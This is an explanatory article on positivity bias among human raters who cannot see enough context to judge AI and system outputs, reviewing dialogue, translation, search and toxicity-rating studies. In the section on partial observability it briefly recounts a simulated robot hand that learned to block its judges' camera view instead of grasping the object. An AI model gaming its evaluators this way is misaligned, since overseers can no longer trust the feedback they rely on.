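# Positivity bias in human raters who lack enough information to judge a system's output

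## What does a rater need before a rating can be trusted?

Positivity bias, in the evaluation of AI systems, is the tendency of people who cannot judge a system's output to rate it more favourably than informed people would. Developers of chatbots, search engines and recommendation systems pay people to rate the output, and those raters often see only part of the information they need. Suppose a rater has to mark one message from a film-recommendation chatbot, "You should watch Super", as relevant or not relevant to the user's request, but cannot see the request. Even a rater who knows that *Super* is a 2010 action comedy about an ordinary man who makes himself into a superhero cannot tell whether the user wanted a comedy, a documentary or a children's film.

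The wording of the message is invented, but the recommendation comes from a real conversation in which one person played the recommender for another. The conversation is in the data that Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) used in *Context Does Matter* to study how much of a conversation raters need to see. The user had asked for a good family film like *Real Steel* or *The Lego Movie*. *Super* is a violent film, so a rater who sees the request has a reason to mark the recommendation down, while a rater who sees only the message finds nothing in it that counts against the recommendation.

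Whether *Super* was a good answer also depends on whether "good" means relevant or useful. An output is relevant if it answers what the user asked for. In the task that Siro and colleagues set, a recommended film was relevant if it fitted the user's stated wishes about genre, actor, director and so on. An output is useful if it serves the particular user's need. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (2025) points out that a document can match a search query without helping the person searching, or miss the query and still provide what the task required. The *Super* conversation is an example of the second case, because the film was a poor match for a family-film request but the user showed interest in it.

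A rater therefore needs more information to judge usefulness than to judge relevance. Someone who knows the film can judge relevance from the request alone, but usefulness depends on tastes and circumstances that the user may never have stated. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025) draws on search datasets in which outsiders labeled relevance and the real users labeled usefulness. An outsider judging usefulness needs some evidence of how the user took the answer, so Siro and colleagues also showed their usefulness raters the user's next message.

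### How ratings are collected and used

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating task as having three parts: an output, instructions for rating it, and a set of permitted answers. The rater may judge one output at a time ("Is this response helpful? Yes or No") or compare two and pick the better. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on text-generating systems, also lists star ratings, rankings of several outputs, written comments and direct corrections. The simple formats are cheap to collect and easy to average, but they leave out whatever else the rater noticed, including any doubt about being able to judge.

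Individual raters make mistakes, so evaluators usually send each item to several raters and combine their answers into a single label, often by majority vote. Siro and colleagues hired three raters per response through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who rated relevance on a two-point scale and usefulness on a three-point scale. Voting can correct errors that raters make independently, but not errors they all share, and raters who are all missing the same request may well make the same assumption about what it said.

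Most forms also require an answer. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating a forced choice when the rater must select exactly one option rather than every option that seems reasonable. Here the term is used more narrowly, for a rating form with no way to say "I cannot tell". Adding a "Maybe" button does not fully solve the problem, because in their scheme "Maybe" means that both Yes and No are reasonable answers. For the *Super* message, the request may well settle the answer, but the rater cannot see it. A form that uses the same option for both cases will make a lack of information look like an ambiguous item.

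Survey researchers also have to decide whether to offer a "don't know" option. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) reports that many polling organisations offer no explicit one on questions about attitudes, following advice that Krosnick and colleagues published in 2002. But opinion polls ask people about their own views, and a hesitant respondent may have one that a little pressure brings out, whereas a rater who doesn't know what somebody else typed into a chatbot can't find out by being pressed for an answer.

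Evaluators use the finished labels to compare systems, or versions of one system, by the share of favourable labels each receives. They also use them to check automated judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people, by counting how often the judge agrees with the human label. Developers use the labels to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, people rate or compare sample outputs. The developers then fit a "reward model" that predicts those ratings and adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score well with the reward model. By the time a label is used, it is only "relevant" or "not relevant", so whoever uses it cannot tell an informed verdict from a guess.

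### Not shown, or not able to judge

A rater may lack information because the evaluator withheld something or because the rater doesn't know enough to judge what is on the screen. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats these as separate problems. It calls the first partial observability and gives the example of a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object. The human judges saw two-dimensional images of a three-dimensional scene, so they could not tell whether the hand had reached the object or was only blocking their view of it, and the robot learned to block the view. The judges understood grasping but needed another camera angle.

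A better view does not help with the second problem, the difficulty of judging hard tasks. The same survey reports an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. The survey classes partial observability as tractable, meaning that better methods could deal with it inside the existing training procedure, but it classes the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental.

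The border between the two is not sharp. A rater who has the full source document but skims it because they are paid by the item has in effect not seen it, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts this as partial observability too. The *Super* case can also change from one kind to the other. If the rater is shown the request for a family film but has never heard of *Super*, they still cannot answer, though a minute's search would settle it.

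An evaluator can restore withheld context, but missing knowledge calls for training, expert raters or some other kind of help. Raters are probably also more aware of missing context than of missing knowledge. A rater who cannot see the request can notice that it is missing, and would have a reason to choose "I cannot tell" if the form allowed it, while one who misreads a legal argument or a piece of code may feel perfectly able to judge it.

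### What agreement between raters measures

Evaluators rarely have a correct answer to check their raters against, so they tend to report how far the raters agree with one another. The raw percentage of matching labels flatters the raters, because some matches come about by luck. Two people who label by tossing fair coins will agree half the time, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the proportion of items on which two raters agree, and Pₑ the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

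κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Two raters might judge the same 100 film recommendations and both mark 60 relevant, both mark 20 not relevant, and disagree on the other 20, with each rater marking ten of those relevant. They agree on 80 items, so Pₒ is 0.80. Each has used "relevant" 70 times. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would agree on "relevant" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on "not relevant" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. That is "moderate" agreement under a widely used convention, although not all researchers accept its cut-offs.

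Now suppose the same two raters use "relevant" more often. Both mark 80 items relevant, they split on the remaining 20 as before, and they never agree on a "not relevant". Raw agreement is still 80%, but each rater has now used "relevant" 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, James (2026) warns that lopsided labels can produce a low kappa alongside high raw agreement. Positivity bias makes labels lopsided, so a change in kappa between two rating conditions may partly reflect a change in how often raters said yes.

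Agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, but James stresses that it does not establish that they are measuring the right thing. Two raters who see none of the users' requests could both mark as relevant any message that names a film. They would agree on every item without knowing what any user wanted. Their kappa would be 1 if some messages name a film and some do not (otherwise chance agreement is also 1 and kappa is undefined). Uninformed raters can therefore agree closely and still share a strong bias. To detect the bias, an evaluator has to compare their labels with those of people who had the information, ideally the users themselves.

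### Other things that go by the name "positivity bias"

"Positivity bias" has several older meanings, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. In psychology it often refers to the Pollyanna principle, the claim that people remember pleasant things more accurately than unpleasant ones and use positive words more often and in more varied ways than negative ones. This claim is about memory and language in general, regardless of what the person knows.

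Researchers who study how people teach machines use "positivity bias" to mean a surplus of praise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative signals. On average, 69.8% of the signals were positive. Most participants already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, which counted against the researchers' initial explanation that the robot was earning praise by improving. Several participants said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on criticism because the robot did not visibly react to it.

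*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) also found that people gave more positive than negative feedback. Fourteen participants watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, and half of the recordings showed plain failures. The ratio of positive to negative signals averaged 1.71 for a robot with an ordinary face and 2.65 for one with large, childlike eyes, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). Participants could see the robot fail, so missing information does not explain their generosity. The study does not show whether raters who cannot judge an output are also swayed by a similar kindness, or by a more general habit such as acquiescence (answering yes whatever the question) or truth bias (believing statements too readily).

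In commerce, "positivity bias" describes the skew of voluntary ratings. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) explains that reviews on most platforms cluster at the favourable end of the scale, and that the average is a biased estimate of quality because reviewers choose whether to post. Siro and colleagues, who concluded that raters without enough information tend to judge a system favourably, took the term from a study of such ratings.

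*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) covers 173,886 text chats between Samsung customers and human support agents over one year. At the end of each chat the customer could rate it from one to five stars, and 16.2% did. Of those ratings, 79.7% were neutral or better (three stars or more). The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats to predict customer dissatisfaction from the text and the pauses, then ran it on the unrated chats. It classed only 45.5% of the unrated chats as neutral or better.

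The size of that gap is uncertain. The network was right about 81% of the time on rated chats, but nobody knows the true verdicts on the unrated ones. Three people read 100 of the unrated chats and judged whether each customer had been satisfied. The network's agreement with their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.296, well below the 0.52 in the worked example above, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions need further validation. Self-selection also does not always favour the product. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) reports that, in a set of 238,809 reviews from four online retailers, people who reviewed on their own initiative gave 3.88 stars on average, while people who had received an email asking for a review gave 4.3.

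Even if the Samsung estimate is exactly right, it is about who answers a survey. The customers who left ratings had taken part in the whole chat and knew what they had come for, so they were about as well informed as raters can be. The researchers attribute the high ratings to less satisfied customers, who tended to leave without rating. A paid rater does not choose which chats to rate in this way, and may not know what the user wanted. The Samsung study is therefore a source for the name of the effect in the dialogue study, but not evidence that the effect exists. That evidence has to come from experiments in which raters judge the same outputs with more information and with less.

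## What happened when raters were shown less of a conversation?

Siro and colleagues tested the effect of showing raters less of a conversation because they had done this in their own earlier work. They had asked crowdworkers to rate three responses from each conversation and, to save effort, had shown them only a few of the preceding messages. Siro (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Rethinking the Human-Centered Evaluation of Conversational Systems* that the team had assumed this was enough context and then decided to check. They did not set out to show that raters are generous, and they warn in their paper's introduction that raters without much context could be either too generous or too harsh.

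### Forty conversations, three amounts of context

Siro and colleagues took responses from 40 chats in ReDial, a public collection of more than 11,000 film-recommendation chats between pairs of people. These chats typically ran to 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each. Raters judged the same responses with zero, three or seven earlier messages visible. The researchers call the seven-message condition "full context" because, in chats this short, seven messages usually cover most or all of what came before.

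Raters in the "no context" condition still saw the current turn, meaning the user's latest message and the response to it. If that message stated what the user wanted, the rater had most of the necessary information. But if the user had written something like "Do you know any others like that?" (an invented example), the rater could not tell what "that" referred to.

Relevance raters first noted whether the response recommended a film, and judged its relevance only if it did. Usefulness raters marked every response as very, somewhat or not useful. They saw the user's next message in all three conditions, so even those shown no earlier messages had some evidence for their ratings.

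The raters were US workers with an accuracy of at least 97% over 5,000 past tasks. They earned about $14 an hour and did not know what the experiment was about. To catch careless work, the researchers asked raters to count the messages on the screen and name the last film mentioned in the response. They rejected 10% of the completed tasks and collected new labels for them. These checks make random clicking an unlikely explanation for the results, but they do not rule out guessing, because a rater could pass them without knowing what the user asked for.

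With three raters per response, each condition produced 120 judgements of relevance and 120 of usefulness, which the researchers combined by majority vote.

### More favourable labels without context

Raters marked more responses as relevant, and more as useful, when they saw no earlier messages than when they saw three or seven. The claim of positivity bias is based on these two comparisons, which the researchers present in bar charts without exact figures.

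One sentence in the paper's introduction appears to report the opposite, that the entire dialogue "yields higher relevance ratings". The same claim in the abstract reads "higher-quality relevance ratings", which fits the results, so the introduction is probably missing a word. The thesis repeats the introduction's wording.

Raters agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation, with kappa rising from 0.53 with no earlier messages to 0.61 with three and 0.70 with seven. The researchers think this is because users tend to state their preferences early in a chat, so raters who see more of it are more likely to see those preferences. For usefulness, kappa rose from 0.64 with no earlier messages to 0.68 with three, then fell to 0.56 with seven. Here the full history sometimes conflicted with the user's next message. For example, the recommender might suggest a film the user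 had already seen, and the user might reply that they planned to watch it. One rater could then rely on the history and another on the reply.

The paper reports that all six kappas are statistically significant, which means that raters agreed more than chance would produce in each condition. This does not show that agreement differed between conditions. The low relevance kappa without context may be partly due to more lopsided labels.

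Siro and colleagues also checked how often a response received the same label in two different conditions:

| Earlier messages shown | Same relevance label | Same usefulness label |
|---|---|---|
| None vs three | 58.5% | 41.7% |
| None vs seven | 61.0% | 14.6% |
| Three vs seven | 68.3% | 28.3% |

For relevance, 39% of the labels differed between no context and full context, and 32% differed between the two conditions in which raters had some context. Some of the 39% is likely to be ordinary disagreement rather than an effect of the missing messages, because three new raters would probably change some of the labels even if they saw the same screen. The researchers did not repeat a condition to measure how often this happens.

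The usefulness figures are stranger. Raters who saw no context agreed fairly well with one another, as did raters who saw all of it, yet the two groups gave the same final label to only 14.6% of responses. If one group had picked among the three labels at random, about a third would have matched. An overlap well below that suggests that the whole distribution moved, for instance from mostly "very useful" to mostly lower labels. This fits the shift that the researchers describe, but its size is surprising because both groups could read the user's reaction. The paper does not report how many responses moved from each label to each of the others.

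### Why raters might have said yes

Siro and colleagues suggest that raters without context marked responses as relevant because they had no evidence to the contrary. The trend was strongest when the user's visible message was chatty or referred to something earlier, such as a film or the original request. In those cases, raters had to guess what the user had asked for. The researchers conclude from this that raters who lack context have a positivity bias.

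The hidden messages might contain a reason to rate a response higher as easily as a reason to rate it lower, so missing evidence favours "relevant" over "not relevant" only if raters assume a response is acceptable until something shows otherwise. The researchers inferred this assumption from the direction of the ratings and did not test it separately.

Another explanation is that the raters were answering an easier question. A rater who sees only "Can you recommend something good?" may take it for the whole request. Almost any decent film would satisfy that request, so the rater confidently marks the response as relevant. That judgement is correct for the visible message, but the researchers wanted the response judged against the whole conversation.

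The difference matters because a cannot-tell option would help only the raters who know that they are guessing. Existing data could help separate the two explanations. The team published the labels for each condition in a separate file on GitHub, in *Effects of Dialogue Context* under the username Clemenciah. The files also record how confident raters felt, how easy they found the task and how useful they found the context, none of which the team used in the paper. Without context, raters who knew they were guessing should be less confident than raters who saw everything, while those who took the visible message for the whole request should be about as confident.

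### How well does the conclusion hold up?

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the size of the shift is unclear. The vertical axis of the relevance chart is labelled as a number of turns and runs to 60, but there were only 40 responses, so it may show percentages instead. The chapter of Siro's thesis that reprints the experiment doesn't add exact shares or a significance test for the shift.

The overlap figures allow a rough estimate of how large an effect a study of this size could detect. The three relevance percentages correspond exactly to 24, 25 and 28 out of 41, although the study describes 40 responses. If there were 41 responses, 16 labels differed between no context and full context. If context had no systematic effect, each of the 16 would be equally likely to differ in either direction. At least 13 would have to differ in the same direction to reach statistical significance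 at the usual 5% level. That would be a net gain of ten "relevant" labels, or about 24 percentage points. A smaller shift might still be real, but this test could not reliably distinguish it from chance.

The calculation assumes that the overlaps compare majority labels and that every change was a switch between "relevant" and "not relevant". It also shows that some of the published figures differ very little. The rise in overlap from 58.5% to 61.0%, for example, is a difference of one response.

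The "system" in these conversations was also a person. People can misread a request, as the suggestion of *Super* for a family-film night shows, but they are unlikely to invent a film or reply with nonsense. If most of the suggestions were reasonable, a rater who could not see the request and guessed "relevant" would often have been right. The same guess would be wrong more often with a poor chatbot, but the experiment does not show whether raters would keep making it after seeing a run of bad responses.

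Judging by the published description of the task, the raters had no "cannot tell" option either. They could record that a response contained no recommendation, but otherwise they had to rate the recommendation as relevant or not relevant. The middle level of the usefulness scale was no substitute, because it meant that the response partly met the user's needs. The experiment therefore measures which answer raters give when they have to choose, including any who might have preferred not to.

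The team had offered such an option before. In the earlier satisfaction study, which Siro's thesis also includes, raters could answer "Can't say" about relevance if the user had expressed no opinion of the recommended film. The thesis prints one sample conversation with its ratings. The user asks for newer films and has no other preference, the recommender suggests *Thor: Ragnarok* or *Justice League*, and the user replies that they have seen neither. Two raters chose "Can't say" and the third chose "Relevant". The next suggestion, *Split*, which the user also said they hadn't seen, again received two "Can't say" ratings and one "Relevant". Under the instructions, "Can't say" was clearly the right answer in both cases, so raters seem to give at least some favourable labels even when they can decline to judge. However, the researchers chose this one conversation as an illustration, so it can't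 show how common the behaviour is.

The experiment also lacks ratings from the users themselves, which Siro and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It can therefore show that raters with less context were more favourable than raters with more, but not directly that they were too favourable. Concluding that they were too favourable requires treating the better-informed labels as closer to the truth. This is reasonable for relevance, because the request is often in the messages that the no-context raters could not read. It is harder to defend for usefulness. Raters agreed with each other less when they saw seven earlier messages than when they saw three, and the researchers used the three-message labels as their standard of comparison in a later phase, which tried summaries and the user's first request as substitutes for the missing context.

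Siro and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn that the results may be specific to this task or dataset. Their general claim about people who lack information is therefore broader than their evidence. The experiment supports only the claim that, for short human conversations about films, raters who had to judge without seeing the earlier messages gave more favourable ratings, by an unknown amount.

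### Hiding the user's reply

The same team tested a different kind of missing information in a second experiment. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) selected 100 exchanges from ReDial, each from a different conversation, in which the user plainly asked for a film or stated a preference. All raters saw the user's message and the system's response, but only some saw the user's next message, which might accept the suggestion, reject it or change the subject.

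Eighty-four Mechanical Turk workers scored responses for relevance, usefulness, interestingness (how engaging the response was) and explanation quality (how clearly it justified the recommendation). They used a slider from 0 to 100, and three workers scored each exchange on each quality. The researchers assigned workers to the two conditions at random and asked them to give reasons for their scores.

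The researchers also asked two experts to rate user satisfaction, to check the workers' scores against a better-informed view. They then calculated the correlation between the workers' scores on each quality and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Quality | Median score, reply hidden | Median score, reply shown | Significant difference in means? | Correlation with experts, hidden | Correlation with experts, shown |
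|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Relevance | 71 | 65 | No | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 | Yes | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25 | 22 | No | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The usefulness result is what we would expect from positivity bias, since raters who could not see how the user reacted gave higher scores than those who could. Mean relevance scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions, although the median fell by six points. This fits too, because raters could see the request in both conditions and did not need the user's reply to judge whether the film matched it.

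However, the two groups of usefulness raters had different instructions. Siro and colleagues told those who saw the reply to rely on it when judging usefulness. For example, a relevant suggestion was not much help if the user had already watched the film. Some of the 14-point fall may therefore come from a more demanding definition of usefulness rather than from correcting favourable guesses.

When raters did not see the reply, usefulness scores had a similar distribution to relevance scores. The researchers think that these raters had too little information to judge usefulness and judged relevance instead, which makes their high scores look less like generosity. Judging relevance works well enough when a user likes every film that fits the request, but it overrates a fitting film that the user has already seen or dislikes because of its lead actor.

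Seeing the user's reply lowered usefulness scores overall but raised some of them. When raters could see the reply, fewer scores fell in the lowest fifth of the scale and more fell between 30 and 70. Some users were curious about a film that did not match their request, and raters gave the recommender credit for this. So without the reply, raters overrated some responses and underrated others.

### Guesses and expert ratings

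This experiment also produced some direct evidence of guessing. When the researchers asked raters which sources they had relied on, most named the user's request and the response. When the reply was hidden, some said they had made an educated guess about relevance or usefulness. The researchers did not compare the scores of raters who guessed with those of raters who didn't, so the study doesn't show whether guesses are more favourable than other ratings.

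Other raters made up for the missing context with outside information. A few searched online, and some judged usefulness by a film's general reputation even when the user's own reaction was visible. One wrote, "The movie seems to be liked by many so it is useful." Another objected that a film was "not rated highly". Raters who rely on reputation will overrate popular films and underrate obscure ones, whatever the user wanted. Whether this raises the average score depends on which films the system tends to recommend.

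The correlations with the experts' ratings are the closest either study comes to checking accuracy. On usefulness, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66 when raters saw the reply, which suggests that the lower scores were also more accurate. But even if the experts rated all 100 exchanges, a gap this large between two independent samples would arise by chance about one time in five. The experts may have rated fewer, since the paper reports a correlation of 0.31 as not significant, and across 100 exchanges it normally would be. A comparison that accounted for the shared exchanges could be more precise, but the paper does not include one.

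When raters saw the reply, the relevance correlation fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.51, perhaps because the experts were rating overall satisfaction, which is closer to usefulness than to relevance. The reply may also have distracted the raters. Siro and colleagues found that raters often gave high relevance scores to films that did not fit the request if the user accepted them, and low scores to films that did fit if the user disliked them. Agreement on relevance also fell, from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.57, although the reply helped raters judge usefulness.

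Siro and colleagues argue that the reply nevertheless improved agreement where the request was vague or complicated, or where the rater did not know the film. They looked at the half of the exchanges on which raters had disagreed most without the reply. Of these 48 to 50 exchanges, between 18 (for relevance) and 25 (for interestingness) were among the more agreed-upon exchanges once raters could see the reply. But if the researchers split each condition at its own median, as they appear to have done, about half would move this way by chance. The counts are no higher than that, so they are not evidence that the reply made raters agree. The researchers' reading of individual cases does make it plausible that a user's reaction can help a rater who has never heard of the film.

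### When less information lowered the score

Interestingness showed the opposite effect, with lower scores when raters could not see the user's reply. The median score was 37 without the reply and 50 with it, and the difference in means was significant. The share of exchanges scoring 90 or more was 2% without the reply and 7% with it.

The slider may have contributed to the low ratings because it started at 0, which the researchers describe as neutral but which is also the worst possible score. A rater with no opinion who barely moved the slider would have recorded a low rating. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the usefulness slider also started at 0 and raters who weren't shown the reply still gave high usefulness scores.

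A better explanation is that raters relied on different evidence for the two questions. If they could not tell whether a film was useful to the user, they could still check whether it matched the request, and in this dataset it usually did. But they had only the wording to go on if they could not tell whether the user found a response interesting. Their written reasons show that they expected a lot from a response before calling it interesting, and most film suggestions in a casual chat are fairly plain. A user's reply such as "that's interesting" or "you are funny" gave them a reason to raise the score.

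The higher scores were not clearly more accurate. People often say "sounds good" to be polite, and raters who took such replies as sincere may have scored the responses too generously. The correlation with the experts was weak in both conditions, rising only from 0.31 to 0.39. The interestingness result is therefore firm evidence that hiding information can lower ratings, but weak evidence that raters without the information were too harsh.

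Even so, the result counts against the general conclusion of the first experiment. If a lack of information always made raters more favourable, hiding the reply should have raised interestingness scores too. The result also makes uninformed ratings harder to correct. In this experiment, hiding the reply raised the median for one quality by 14 points and lowered it for another by 13, so a single correction would have made one of the two worse. If missing information only ever raised scores, an evaluator could treat uninformed ratings as an upper limit on quality or subtract a fixed amount from them.

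Both experiments use the same collection of film chats, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Siro's 2025 thesis reprints the two studies as consecutive chapters but does not repeat either with new conversations.

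## Does missing context raise ratings in other tasks too?

Conversations about films are a narrow basis for a claim about raters in general. Researchers in machine translation, web search and content moderation have also compared ratings made with more and with less context. Most of them wanted to know whether ratings are accurate when collected cheaply, by showing one item at a time to whoever is available, and were not looking for positivity bias.

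### Translations that look right on their own

Evaluators of machine translation have usually shown raters single sentences in random order. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) used this method and reported that a system had matched professional translators, meaning that its quality scores did not differ significantly from theirs.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the raters had missed errors because they could not see the surrounding article. They asked professional translators to choose the better of the human and machine translations of the same news articles, with ties allowed. The translators compared both single sentences and whole articles of about eight sentences. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better, while the other saw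 only the English and judged which version was better English.

When the translators judged meaning, they preferred the machine's version in 50% of the single-sentence comparisons but 37% of the whole-article ones. Leaving out ties, they chose the human version 86 times out of 189 for sentences, which is no better than chance, and 104 times out of 178 for articles, which is a significant preference. When they judged the quality of the English, they preferred the human version even for single sentences, but their preference for the machine's version still fell from 32% to 22% when they saw whole articles. In one article, the machine gave the same app three different names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one of these names would have had no way to notice the inconsistency.

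This fits the idea that missing context makes a system look better, but a choice between two versions cannot show whether raters became more lenient. Raters who gave both versions the benefit of the doubt would find it harder to tell them apart. The sentences and articles were also separate samples, and a whole article gives raters more chances to notice a difference. But that would strengthen an existing preference, and when raters compared single sentences for meaning, slightly more votes went to the machine.

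Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, give an example of an error that can't be detected from a single sentence. Their system translated the English subtitles "Veronica, thank you, but you saw what happened. We all did." into Russian. Russian has no equivalent of the bare "did", so the system had to supply a full verb. It wrote "My vse khoteli", which means "We all wanted to". A rater who sees only "We all did" has no grounds to reject this, because it would be correct if somebody had just asked, "Did you want to leave?" The previous sentence shows that the verb should have been "saw".

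Raters judged translations of 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences. In 211 pairs, at least one translation was bad on its own. In another 140, both translations passed on their own but did not work together. So about 40% of the faulty pairs looked fine until the raters saw the two sentences side by side.

However, the instructions told raters to pass any translation that would be reasonable in some context. The 40% therefore shows how much this lenient rule can miss, but it does not show whether raters would have been lenient without it. The raters also rechecked only pairs that had already passed, so context could lower a verdict but never raise one.

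*Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021) came closer to ordinary practice. Eight professional translators rated Brazilian Portuguese translations of 513 English sentences, some shown alone in random order and others with the full text on the screen. Castilho chose material that would make isolated sentences hard to judge, such as novels with a female narrator. Portuguese adjectives often show the speaker's gender, so "I'm tired" should be "estou cansada" if the narrator is a woman, but a rater who sees only that sentence cannot tell that the masculine "cansado" is wrong. Castilho reports that translators repeatedly misjudged sentences they saw alone. Yet they agreed with one another about meaning roughly as well as when they saw the full text. On one set of sentences, kappa was 0.32 for sentences seen alone and 0.29 with the full text, and on the other it was 0.23 and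 0.22, so checking for low agreement would not have revealed the problem.

The translators' awareness of missing context seems to have depended on how they were asked about it. *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021) reports questionnaires from two phases of this work. In the first, five translators were slightly more inclined to say they had recognised every problem after rating lone sentences (5.2 out of 6) than after rating full texts (4.8). In the second, eight translators largely agreed that they could have judged the lone sentences more accurately with the full text (5.12 out of 6). Raters may know that context would help and still feel they have missed nothing. The groups were small, though, and the full-text task in the first phase was unusually tiring because it required a single score for a whole document.

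Not all missing information changes the ratings. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, hid the English source and showed the whole Portuguese translation. Four professional translators rated it from 1 to 5, then rated it again a week later with the source. In a test of one system, the average was 3.7 without the source and 3.8 with it. In a test of two systems, one averaged 3.8 both times and the other went from 4.7 to 4.6 with the source.

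The raters were no more generous when they could not see the source text. Picinini and Castilho's explanation is that raters rarely needed the source to find a fault. By their count, 325 of the 333 errors could be detected from the Portuguese alone. A passage about the Great Wall of China, for example, used three different words for "wall", including the one for the wall of a room. The study had only four raters, and their individual averages in the first test moved by as much as 0.4 in either direction, so it could have missed a small shift.

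### Search results for somebody else's query

A person hired to rate web search results has to guess what the person who typed the query was looking for. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid raters to contribute queries from their own Google histories. They later sent each query to its owner and to five other raters, without saying whose it was. The raters compared two sets of ten results and chose the better set or stated no preference. In five of the six experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse, for example by removing the third word of the query before running the search.

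Owners preferred the better set more strongly than other raters did in all five of these experiments, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. The difference was small, at most 0.049 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the worse set) to 1 (always choosing the better set). It could still affect how many raters an evaluation needs. In the experiment with the missing word, 24 owners would have been enough to establish which set was better, whereas it would have taken 43 other raters.

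This is evidence that uninformed raters are less accurate, but not that they are too favourable, because raters could not favour one set without marking down the other. The non-owners also showed their uncertainty differently across experiments. In one they chose "no preference" more often than the owners did, and in the missing-word experiment they more often chose the worse set.

The sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's ranking that the paper does not describe. Ordinary raters had scored the change poorly, but it looked roughly neutral in data from live searches. Non-owners, who were less informed, again disliked it, while owners were close to neutral.

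Grades given to one result at a time could reveal leniency more directly. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) collected new grades for TREC Deep Learning 2019, a standard set of queries and passages for testing search systems. The queries come with no description of what the searcher wanted. In a pilot on ten queries, some confused the new raters. "Dog day afternoon meaning", for instance, could refer to a phrase or a film.

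| Grade | Share of original labels | Share of pilot labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly relevant | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Highly relevant | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| Related | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| Not relevant | 48.7% | 56.0% |

The pilot raters' grades are mixed evidence for positivity bias. The top grade was almost eight times as common in their ratings as in the original labels, but they gave one of the top two grades to 22.6% of passages, compared with 32.3% in the original labels, and they called more passages "not relevant". They told the researchers they were unsure where one level of relevance ended and the next began, which could explain why they used the top two grades so differently.

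The two columns are also not safely comparable. The original shares come from 1,143 judgements and the pilot shares from 600, so even at best more than 500 of the original judgements have no counterpart in the pilot. The paper does not show that the rest cover the same passages. The original raters had no description of the searcher's aim either, so the columns do not compare informed raters with uninformed ones.

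In the main study, eight search researchers regraded passages from the original collection, two per query. They often gave lower grades than the original raters had, although they raised the grades of 13% of a sample of 800 passages originally marked "not relevant". They also wrote down what they thought each searcher wanted. Their notes suggest that a rater who doesn't know what the user wanted can imagine a demanding user as easily as an undemanding one. For a query about speech problems caused by cerebral palsy, one rater imagined the sibling of a patient. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, and marked nearly everything "not relevant".

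Missing context also lowered grades when it made the passage itself unclear. Some passages answered a question about goldfish but referred to the fish only as "it" or "they". Some raters said they thought such a passage was relevant but could not mark it relevant because it did not make sense on its own.

Raters with a vague request may also base their standard on what they have just read. Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), in *Relatively Relevant*, looked at pairs of nearly identical documents that the same rater had judged for the same query. In one collection, pairs with the same label were on average 207 documents apart in the judging order, while pairs with different labels were 455 apart. The raters' standards had apparently drifted between the two judgments. Such drift could raise or lower grades, depending on the order of the documents. The researchers suspected that vague queries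 contribute to it but did not test this.

### Insults with and without the conversation

If missing information makes raters more favourable, posts in a content moderation task should seem less abusive to them when the rest of the conversation is hidden.

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) found that raters without context judged comments more favorably. Two separate groups of crowdworkers rated the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and one group also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The group without context marked 11 comments (4.4%) as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away, while the group with context marked 16 (6.4%). The paper lists "Great argument!" among the comments that are hard to judge alone, because it sounds friendly unless the rater sees that it answers someone who has just called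 another person stupid.

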